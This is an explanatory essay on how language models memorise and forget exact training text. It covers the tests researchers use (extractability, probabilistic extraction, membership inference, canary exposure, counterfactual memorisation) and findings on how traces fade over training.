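# How language models keep and lose exact training text, and what this shows about generalisation

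## Training text, training steps and checkpoints

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little as the model processes a large body of text. The finished weights take up far less space than that text, but a model can still reproduce some passages word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. The set of passages a model can reproduce changes during training.

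Software licences are a common example of text that models reproduce exactly. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) gave OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one). One document began with the notice that programmers paste at the top of a source file, with a copyright line for 2013 followed by a statement that the Apache License covers the file. The model produced the next 25 tokens exactly, ending at "You may obtain a copy". *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer case with the same licence. When given 50 tokens of it, four models from the open GPT-Neo family, the largest about fifty times the size of the smallest, all returned the next 50 without an error.

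### Three explanations of an exact completion

The obvious explanation is that the model has stored the notice as a string. The notice occurs many times in the training data, and training on each occurrence moved the weights towards the same continuation, until they held enough information about this particular sequence of tokens to reproduce it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives software licences and Bible quotations as examples of texts that models recite after heavy repetition.

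However, programmers also paste the notice with a different year, copyright holder or comment marks, and a model might assemble the exact string from these near copies without having trained on it. A model can produce some strings without having seen any copies. For example, a list that counts upwards in Roman numerals has one sensible continuation, so a model that has learned to count can predict it. This probably doesn't explain how a model reproduces licence text, but it could explain how it reproduces many of the numbered lists, tables and repeated phrases in training data.

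The output looks the same in all three cases, but deleting text from the training data and training the model again should affect each case differently. If the model can complete the string only because it stored it, it should no longer be able to once every exact occurrence is deleted. If it assembles the string from near copies, it should still complete it after that deletion, but not after the near copies are deleted too. If it predicts the string from a pattern, it should still complete it after both deletions.

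Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an experiment that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They picked 1,000 strings that OLMo-2-1B completed, removed every exact occurrence from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4% of the strings, so most of them could be completed without an exact copy in the training text. This doesn't show whether the original model had stored those strings, because a model may well store a string that it could also have pieced together.

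A model can complete a string that occurs only once in its training data without having learned it from that occurrence. The Stanford AI Lab describes a passage of medical abbreviations that occurs once in the training data of the model Pythia 6.9B, and that the model completes exactly. A checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from before training reached the passage also completed it. The abbreviations and their expansions are standard in medicine, so near copies elsewhere in the data are a likely source, though the test does not establish this.

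To check whether their larger models were simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the strings, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the collection the strings came from, completed 40%. The sample deliberately over-represents repeated strings, so neither figure describes ordinary text. Still, the gap suggests that patterns any model would learn account for a small share of exact completions. The comparison cannot show whether GPT-Neo stored a string or assembled it from near copies, because the near copies are in the same collection as the originals.

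### What one training step does

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. Fifty tokens average about 25 words in the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public collection that GPT-Neo was trained on. Two strings that a reader would call the same can become different token sequences, because a change in capitalisation can change how the tokenizer splits them.

For each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training scores these predictions by the cross-entropy loss. For a string of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

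$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^{L}$. The experiments above generate text with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The model therefore completes 25 tokens exactly only if the right token ranks first at all 25 positions. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right at each position would do this in about 7% of attempts.

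The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate in which a small change would raise the loss. A training step moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s\, g_s,$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient at step $s$ and $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Most large models use a refinement called Adam, which rescales the move for each weight and blends in the gradients of recent steps, so that a piece of text goes on affecting the weights for some steps after its own.

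Each training step computes the gradient from a batch, a group of sequences that the model processes together. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so a 64-token string makes up one part in 32,768 of it. The full run has 143,000 steps, and a string that occurs once contributes to the loss in only one of them. The other steps update the same weights using other text. Nothing in the procedure preserves the changes made by an earlier step, so it is surprising that the model retains any rare string.

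The learning rate affects how long a trace of a text can last in the weights, and it changes over the run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, raise it over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 for their smaller model, then lower it gradually to a tenth of that. Bordt and Pawelczyk lower it to zero over the last 10,000 of their 100,000 steps. Text seen late in training therefore changes the weights less, but fewer and smaller updates follow to disturb its trace. The schedule alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

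The other setting is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, by the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ in the usual version. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a common choice, and the learning rate $\eta$ held at 0.0003, a weight changed only by decay would fall to about 5% of its value in 100,000 steps. In practice the learning rate declines during training, so weights shrink less. The gradient also keeps restoring weights that help predict the current text, but not those that helped predict only one old string.

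Researchers test whether a model has learned anything beyond its training text by computing its loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training. A model is overfitted when its loss on the training text is well below its loss on held-out text of the same kind. Both losses are averages over a whole collection, so a model can reproduce a licence perfectly while its predictions on new text keep getting better. A held-out document can still contain words the model trained on, such as a licence notice that also appears in the training text.

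### Why "once" is inexact

One pass through the training data is an epoch. In older, small machine learning experiments, models went through their data dozens of times. Large language models mostly make about one pass, partly because the web supplies more text than most developers can afford to process. Repeating a document more than a handful of times also brings rapidly diminishing returns, as Ettinger and colleagues note, citing earlier experiments. They gathered a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and planned the main stage of training as one epoch over a selection of 5.93 trillion.

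However, that selection contains repeats that its makers added. They first removed duplicates from 38.7 billion web documents. Exact copies of whole documents made up 67% of the total. A second pass removed near-identical documents, which were 23% of what was left, and a third cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence of each. Together, the three passes reduced the number of web documents by 75%. A repeated sentence or short notice can remain after all three, since 50 tokens of ordinary English are well under 500 bytes.

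The makers then reintroduced some repetition by ranking web pages by estimated quality and including the best up to seven times. Their pool of program code held 137 billion tokens and the final selection holds 409 billion, so the average code file appears about three times. Mathematical web pages appear between four and five times on average. After the main stage, training continued for another 100 billion tokens, drawn partly from high-quality web pages and documents in the earlier pool. "One epoch" here means one pass over a list that repeats the better entries.

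Pythia's training runs also differ from a single full pass through the data. Its developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion, so the models trained on it never reached some of the text. A second set of models used a version without near-duplicates, which has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. A paper's claim that a model trained on a string once is only as reliable as the search for copies behind it, and depends on whether that search looked for exact matches or near ones.

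### Pythia and OLMo

To find out when a string entered the weights and how long it stayed, a researcher needs the training text, the order in which the model was trained on it, and copies of the weights saved during training. Few developers release all of these. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built for this purpose at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. The family has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One set of eight was trained on the full Pile and the other on the version without near-duplicates, and all the models in a set were trained on the same data in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, with one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. They also released a tool that shows the contents of the batch at any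 step.

With that record, a researcher can find the step at which a string occurred and test the checkpoints before and after it, as the Stanford group did with its medical abbreviations. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) say they chose Pythia over other model families because the training data differed slightly between GPT-Neo models, some BLOOM models came with only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT came with none.

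OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is larger and more recent. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has base models of 7 and 32 billion weights, and Ai2 published the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. However, according to a footnote in the Olmo 3 report, the published training mixes are reconstructions of what the runs sampled. In March 2026, Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-weight family with a different internal design (Ai2, 2026). Researchers still rely on a few models. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) tracks learning in Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

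This dependence limits what anyone can say about closed models. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced long portions of its articles when given their opening sentences. An outsider can repeat such a test, but cannot find out how often an article or its reprints occurred in the training data or when the model last trained on it, and has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Liu and colleagues note that testers without the training data usually search another large collection for a match as a substitute. A match there shows that the text exists, but does not help decide between the three explanations. Many models with downloadable weights pose the same difficulty because their developers do not release the training data.

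The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion, while the leading commercial developers generally do not publish the size of their models. Larger models in the same family reproduce more of their training text, so percentages measured on the open models probably do not apply to the largest systems. The mechanisms seem more likely to apply, because closed models also learn by predicting tokens and following gradients, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

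A researcher with the training data can check exactly whether a model still reproduces a given string of, say, 25 tokens after many thousands of further training steps. Deciding whether the model has grasped a rule of grammar or arithmetic, by contrast, always involves some interpretation. Finding an exact match is therefore easier than settling whether it tells us anything about such rules or the rest of what the model has learned. On some accounts, copying is an early stage that a model leaves behind once it generalises, while on others a trained model contains no copies at all. Different predictions about which strings should last follow from each account, and researchers can test them using the checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo.

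## How to test whether a string has survived

A string can survive in more than one sense. A checkpoint may reproduce it word for word, rank it above similar strings, or predict it better than the same kind of model trained on the same data without that string. Researchers test for these separately, and a checkpoint can pass one test and fail another on the same string. A claim that a model has forgotten a passage therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

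### Comparing the output token by token

The most common test, which produced the exact completions described earlier, gives a model the opening tokens of a training string and checks whether it reproduces the rest by greedy decoding. Biderman and colleagues call a string k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it from the k tokens before it. They set k at 32 and check the next 32 tokens. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* uses prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and requires the next 50 to match. Rates from the two set-ups aren't comparable, because a longer prompt usually makes the test easier and a longer continuation makes it harder.

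If a model passes the test, it can reproduce the string, but the result doesn't show whether it stored, assembled or predicted it. A failure is weaker evidence, because the same checkpoint might succeed with a longer prompt or a different starting point. Published lists of extractable strings are also far from complete. Running text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing all of Pythia's data at seven checkpoints would have taken more than twice as much compute as the training run. Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3% of the text.

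They also compute a memorisation score, which gives partial credit. If $S$ is the true string and $G$ is the model's output, the score is the share of the 32 continuation tokens that match:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}[G_{32+i} = S_{32+i}].$$

A score of 1 means the string is 32-extractable. Lower scores are harder to interpret, as two invented examples in the same paper show. In the first, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States" and the model outputs "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". Counting the full stop, this scores 0.7, although the name, sex and country are all wrong. In the second, the model gets a defendant's name right but adds an extra word to the next sentence. The phrase "on trial for tax" therefore appears one position later than in the true text, so none of its four words counts and the score is 0.3.

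When a model generates text, one early mistake can lower the score for the whole continuation, because the model continues from its own wrong token. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, avoid this by giving the model the true preceding text at every position. They count a token as memorised if the model ranks it first, and report the share of such tokens in a batch or a whole dataset. They call this share exact memorisation, but note that it can also be seen as accuracy. The measure's main weakness is that a model also ranks many correct tokens first in text it never trained on. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained models that got 66% of tokens right in Wikipedia articles they had trained on and 50% in articles held out of training. So most of the 66% does not require memory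 of the particular articles.

### When greedy decoding and probability disagree

Greedy decoding reproduces a continuation only if the model ranks every correct token first, whereas the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Greedy decoding can therefore reproduce one continuation and miss another that has a higher probability.

Suppose the model gives each of 32 correct tokens a probability of 0.6. No other token can have more than 0.4, so greedy decoding reproduces the string every time. If the model instead samples each token according to its probability, it produces the string with probability $0.6^{32}$, or about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose 31 of the correct tokens have probability 0.99 and the remaining one has 0.45, while another token at that position has 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the other token and never reproduces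 the string, but sampling produces it with probability $0.99^{31} \times 0.45 \approx 0.33$.

When checkpoints are compared, the greedy test can record a loss where very little has changed. If the probabilities of the two close tokens in the second example had been reversed at an earlier checkpoint, with 0.5 for the correct token and 0.45 for the other, the string would have been extractable then but not now. Its probability would have fallen only from 37% to 33%.

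Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Given a 50-token prompt, the model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the original. If the model had produced the correct token there, every later correct token would have ranked first. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each position, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation.

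The greedy test may also be hard to repeat when two tokens are almost equally likely. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled strings from the lists that Biderman and colleagues had published for Pythia. They could not confirm 32-extractability for around 10–20% of them, across model sizes. Only a small fraction of individual tokens were affected, so they think the likely cause is small numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original set-up. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two systems that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. This can change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first.

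The explanation is plausible because very few swaps would be needed, but the evidence for it is indirect. If each token had an independent 1-in-200 chance of being swapped, about 15% of 32-token continuations would fail. Retesting only the strings that passed the first time can reveal losses but not gains, and some strings missing from the lists would presumably pass on the second system. The total number of extractable strings may therefore vary less than the set of strings that pass. Eichin and colleagues doubt that requiring all 32 tokens to be correct is a robust definition of memorisation. Researchers comparing checkpoints should at least run them all on the same system, and shouldn't read much into small changes in which strings pass.

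### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues replace the single greedy attempt with a number of random ones. The input is again a training string, split into a prompt and a continuation, together with a fixed rule for sampling. They call the string $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the condition is $1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$, or

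$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}.$$

The string above with one weak token has $p_z \approx 0.33$, so ten attempts have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once. The string whose tokens all have probability 0.6 needs almost 9 million attempts for an even chance. A researcher can calculate $p_z$ without sampling by passing the true string through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes about as much compute as a greedy test.

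On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the Pile, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% with the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and 3.07% with the 12-billion one. With enough sampling attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate what a user would see. With the smaller model and a required 99.9% chance of producing each string, sampling needed more than 169 attempts to match the greedy rate. The choice of test also changed the ranking of two models, as Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower sampling rate for the same number of attempts $n$ and required probability $p$.

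Other researchers have since adopted the method. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a set of tools that check what a model reveals about its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that fill in tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It multiplies together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills in that token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a memorised passage in which a semicolon has replaced a comma, which every exact-match test would miss. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of producing any such close variant.

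With enough attempts, a model might produce a string that it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters. With 500,000 attempts per string, the smaller model reached a 90% chance of producing the string for only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The gap suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the Enron result, but emails from a spam collection are not a close match for company correspondence, so part of the gap may come from the kind of text.

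### How predictable would the string be anyway?

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, make the comparison part of the test. They collect control strings that resemble the training strings in source, format and length but that the model can't have trained on. They score both groups in the same way, and then calculate for each training string $s$

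$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of controls. With 5,000 controls, a string that outscores all of them gets 1/5,001, or 0.02%. The researcher decides beforehand what rate of false positives to accept and claims memorisation only if $\hat p$ is no higher than that.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it. With 50-token prompts and 10-token continuations, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent successes could be due to ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, which turned out to contain text that the model had trained on.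 An exact match of 10 tokens is therefore weak evidence of memory, while a match of 50 is strong evidence.

A matched comparison can also find memory of text that the model would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues took books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and paired each with a later book by the same author. For each pair, they set a threshold at the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, whereas 100,000 attempts per passage would be enough to reproduce only 12.3% of it with 95% certainty. The reproducible share rose to 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. Only one passage of *Killer Instinct* cleared its threshold, so the test doesn't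 find memory of every book in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues would therefore call a string extractable only if it both beats the controls and appears within a realistic number of attempts. They stress that a string below the threshold may still be in the weights in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out. The test also can't distinguish a stored string from one the model pieced together from near copies, because near copies count as training data.

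Membership inference, an older test based on the same kind of comparison, is used to judge whether a string was in a model's training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the string and answers yes if the loss is below some threshold. But a software licence has a low loss in almost any model, and a garbled table may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, explain that the better versions set a separate threshold for each example by comparing models that trained on it with models that did not. They report the test's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, or how many training examples it finds at a fixed false-alarm rate.

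On this basis, they define an example as forgotten if, $k$ steps after training last used it, a given test succeeds at no more than a chosen rate. An example that left no detectable trace counts as forgotten at once, with $k = 0$. The definition depends on the test, since a better one may find a trace where the first found none. A positive result doesn't show whether the model can reproduce the string, because a very slight fall in loss can be enough to detect training.

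### Canaries and exposure

For natural text, a researcher can never be sure that the controls really match. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, get round this with canaries, which are artificial strings that they insert into the training data. They start from a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, choose the digits at random and train a model on data that includes the result. Then they rank the canary by its probability among all the strings they could have inserted. If $S$ is the set of candidates,

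$$\text{exposure} = \log_2|S| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

For example, a canary that ranks 1,024th out of $2^{20}$ candidates, or about a million, has an exposure of $20 - 10 = 10$. Guessing it without the model would take about 524,000 attempts on average. Trying the candidates in the model's order would take 1,024, or 512 times fewer. Each further point of exposure halves the rank, up to a maximum of 20 for a canary in first place. If the model had learned nothing about the canary, the exposure would be 10 or more only about once in 1,024 cases, and the median would be 1.

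The rank that an exposure value implies depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 10 puts the canary 1,024th among $2^{20}$ candidates but first among 1,024. Carlini and colleagues found an exposure of 10 in a version of Google's email-completion model for a canary that they had inserted 10,000 times. They describe the canary as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, but exposure gives only its rank, not its probability. Their extraction methods did not come close to recovering it.

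Greedy decoding can fail to produce a canary even when the canary ranks first. In one model, the canary 281265017 ranked first out of a billion numbers and was about 15 times more probable than the runner-up. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which tests for secret codes hidden in fine-tuning data, therefore measures exposure and recovery separately. Exposure can detect slight increases in the code's probability even when the generated text shows no sign of the code.

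A researcher can avoid computing the probability of every candidate by scoring a random sample and counting how many score at least as well as the canary. In the worked example, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four such candidates. If there are none, the sample is too small to place the canary exactly, so Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate. This estimate can exceed the true maximum. Because some candidates are easier to predict than others, Jagielski and colleagues subtract from each candidate's loss its average loss in models trained without canaries.

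The weakness of canaries is that they don't resemble most training text. A string of random digits has no near copies and follows no pattern, so the cause of a high exposure is clear. But how long a model retains random digits may be a poor guide to how long it retains a paragraph of a novel.

### Training with and without the string

The most direct test of what a model learned from a natural string is to train it again without that string. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorisation of a document $x$ as

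$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ not in the training data}],$$

where $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model ranks first, and the averages run over many models. The result of a single training run varies too much for one pair to settle the matter. They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets and gave each model a random quarter of the documents. For any document there were then about 100 models that had trained on it and 300 that had not, so the same 400 models served for all two million documents. One news report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points.

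Models may still be able to reproduce a document that has a low score. Stock-market notices made from a template scored about 0.04, because the models that had not trained on one notice had trained on others like it. Among documents with at least one near copy, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A software licence could therefore score close to zero even if every model reproduced it exactly. The most difficult documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them hadn't learned them.

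For large models, 400 training runs are out of the question. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models can be enough for an estimate that is right on average, if each document has an even chance of being in the training data, but a single pair gives a noisy result. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, raise a different problem. An average over many runs describes a type of model and a training method, whereas someone who follows a string through training wants to know about one particular model. They write the effect on string $x$ at checkpoint $c$ as

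$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty),$$

where $Y$ measures how well the model predicts $x$, $g$ is the step at which it trained on $x$, and $\infty$ means that it never did. The effect immediately after step $g$ is instantaneous memorisation, the effect at a later checkpoint is persistent, and what remains at the end is residual.

A researcher who uses k-extractability to measure memorisation assumes that the model could not have completed the string without training on it. Lesci and colleagues consider this reasonable for long and complex strings but not for short or simple ones.

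No one can observe what log-probability a model would have given a string if it had not trained on it, so researchers estimate this from the model's checkpoints with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Suppose the average log-probability of the sequences in one batch rises by 30 between the checkpoint before the model trained on them and a later checkpoint, while the average for held-out sequences rises by 20. The model would probably have improved by 20 on the batch without training on it, so the estimated effect of that training is 10. Researchers applied this method to the Pythia models using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, without training any new models. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the training step. It also estimates an average effect for a group of sequences, so it may not reveal a few well-remembered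 strings among many forgotten ones.

### Which test can show what

None of these tests can prove that a model has lost every trace of a string, and a model that fails to reproduce some strings at one checkpoint can reproduce them again later in training. The table counts a string as present if the weights let the model produce or favour it, whatever the source of that ability.

| Test | Presence | Absence | Effect of training on the string itself |
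|---|---|---|---|
| k-extractability | Yes, if the continuation is long | Only failure with that prompt and greedy decoding | No; near copies or a pattern may be enough |
| Memorisation score | Partly; a middling score is ambiguous | No; one extra word can ruin the score | No |
| Token-level exact memorisation | Weakly; many tokens are easy to predict | No | No, without a comparison model |
| Probabilistic extraction with matched controls | Yes, even for strings too improbable to sample | No | Partly; it rules out ordinary predictability but not near copies |
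| Membership inference | Yes, but often only a faint trace | Only failure of that particular test | Yes, if the comparison models differ only in that string |
| Canary exposure | Yes, for inserted strings | No; the trace may not affect the ranking | Yes, if the researcher chose the canary at random |
| Counterfactual memorisation | On average over many models, not for one checkpoint | No; near copies also lower the score | Yes |
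| Difference-in-differences | On average over a batch | No | Yes, on average, if both groups would have improved equally |

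## How memory of a string fades after the model last sees it

A model predicts many tokens correctly even in text it never trained on, so its score on an old passage doesn't by itself show how much it remembers. Researchers also need a control, an estimate of the score the model would have had without training on the passage. They have measured fading in several ways, which differ mainly in the control they use.

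### A new batch without a twin

Tirumala and colleagues trained a model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. They paused to train it once on the collection's entire validation set, which was held out of the training data, and then resumed ordinary training. As training continued, they tracked exact memorisation, the share of the validation set's tokens that the model ranked as the most likely next token.

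In a model with 2.7 billion weights, this share fell quickly at first, by about a percentage point per epoch, and then levelled off, changing by about a tenth of a point or less per epoch at the end. Tirumala and colleagues call the lowest value it reached the forgetting baseline. Larger models had higher baselines, so the researchers conclude that larger models forget less.

However, they do not describe a control model that went through the same training without the new batch. The baseline therefore mixes retained memory with ordinary prediction, which also improves with model size. Suppose that, without training on the batch, a small model would rank the correct token first for 40% of the batch and a large model for 50%. If both retained one percentage point from the training step, their baselines would be 41% and 51%, and the whole gap would come from the large model's better predictions.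 The accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on held-out Wikipedia articles suggests that most of the baseline is ordinary prediction.

The model's score just before it trained on the batch would only partly replace a twin, because the model's predictions on new text keep changing afterwards. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity on the batch kept rising after the share of correct tokens had levelled off. Tirumala and colleagues take this to mean that the model was becoming less confident in its exact predictions. But a model that goes through the same 103 million tokens dozens of times may also overfit, which would raise its perplexity on any held-out text. Without a twin, nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to memory loss.

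Some of their other comparisons avoid this problem because they fix the model size and change only how the batch enters training. When they trained a 125-million-weight model on the batch several times in a row, the baseline rose by about a percentage point. When they spaced the repeats out, with ordinary training in between, it changed by only about a tenth of a point, whatever the interval. Inserting the batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch also made almost no difference. If the models from these runs had no memory of the batch, they should all predict it about equally well, so the extra point from immediate repetition probably comes from training on it.

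### Twin models

Jagielski and colleagues use a second model as a control. They train two models on the same data but give only one of them a small set of extra examples. They then continue training both on the ordinary data and test at intervals whether they can still tell which model saw the extra examples. Because general improvement affects both models, the comparison keeps it from being mistaken for memory of those examples. The researchers either mix the extra examples into the data from the start and remove them at a chosen step, or insert them as a single batch partway through.

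In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the ImageNet collection of photographs. At epoch 50 of 90, they trained one of two twin models ten times on a batch of extra images. They then ran a membership inference test and measured its precision, the share of flagged images that had been in training. Guessing would give 50%. Precision took ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. They set the test to flag 10% of the images that weren't in training, so at 65% precision it would still have flagged about 19% of those that were.

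They also trained a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The canaries were sequences of seven or ten random words, which a speech synthesiser read aloud. Canaries with 20 copies in the data had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them after 50,000 steps. After another 10,000 steps, the exposure was 5.6, so the canaries had become about 330 times harder to guess. By the end of training, 40,000 steps later, it was roughly 2, only slightly above that of canaries the model had never trained on.

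The language model had 110 million weights and made one pass over a version of C4, a large collection of web text, from which the researchers had removed near-duplicates. They inserted a batch of 4,096 canaries made of random tokens, with 256 different canaries repeated between 1 and 100 times each. The twin model had the same starting weights and data order but no canaries. Exposure reached 2 and fell back to the guessing level of about 1 within 10,000 of the run's 83,216 steps. An exposure of 2 only places a canary a quarter of the way down the ranking, so the model was far from reproducing such a string.

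Repetition slowed forgetting in all three experiments. On ImageNet, precision for images that the model had trained on ten times took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. Even then, it was higher than precision after 200 steps for images trained on once. Models also forgot difficult images, on which a fully trained model has a high loss, more slowly than easy ones. Model size had little effect, except that the largest of four classifiers forgot difficult images more slowly. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that even their smallest classifier may have been large enough to memorise a lot.

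Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect on forgetting, but lowering it partway through did. In the ImageNet runs, the learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 60. For images inserted in the epoch before the drop, precision was still high 14,000 steps later. The update from those images was about ten times larger than the updates that followed, so later training took longer to overwrite it. Images inserted just after the drop were forgotten faster than usual, and forgetting returned to its normal speed about two epochs later. Jagielski and colleagues find this faster forgetting more surprising, and suggest that the model's position is unstable immediately after a drop.

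They also compared their test with accuracy, the kind of measure that Tirumala and colleagues used. For difficult images that the model had trained on ten times, accuracy had levelled off after about 20,000 steps, but the membership test still had a precision of about 70%. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show that a trace has stopped fading, or that none is left.

### Why traces fade

Further training doesn't always remove the trace of an earlier example. Jagielski and colleagues show this with k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. They placed three clusters of points on a line, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but allowed only two groups, so the middle cluster had to join one of its neighbours.

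Training began with ten points from each outer cluster, which put the centres near −1 and 1. In one version, points from the middle cluster arrived later and joined the right-hand group because its centre was slightly closer. In the other version, the early data also included one point at −0.01, which was slightly closer to the left-hand centre. It joined that group and moved the centre to about −0.91, so the middle cluster later joined the left-hand group instead. The middle cluster then moved that centre still closer, so more data from the same clusters did not reverse this assignment. In 200 trials, a test based on the result was 97% accurate at detecting whether the early point had been included.

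The k-means loss is non-convex, so it can have several separate low points, and a single training example can decide which one training reaches. A language model's loss is also non-convex. But this effect in k-means requires a cluster that lies almost exactly between two others, and there is no evidence that a single string decides which low point a large model reaches.

Jagielski and colleagues emphasise randomness in explaining why models forget in practice. An attacker who knows every training example and the batch order can repeat the training with and without the inserted examples, and check which result matches the model. The researchers tried this on a simple classifier for small pictures of clothing. For examples inserted in the fifth epoch, the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 more epochs. (A caption in the same paper instead describes perfect accuracy over 45 epochs.) When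 the attacker didn't know the batch order, accuracy declined steadily.

The reason is easiest to see when the model is a single estimate $\theta$ of the average of some data. A training step on example $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{i} = (1-2\eta)\,\theta_{i-1} + 2\eta x.$$

Suppose two training runs differ in one example, which leaves them a distance $d$ apart, and all their later examples are the same. After $k$ more steps, the distance between them is $d(1-2\eta)^k$. With $\eta = 0.01$, it shrinks to less than two billionths of $d$ in 1,000 steps, but it never reaches zero. An attacker who can calculate each run's exact endpoint can therefore always tell the runs apart. For anyone else, random variation from the later examples hides the difference.

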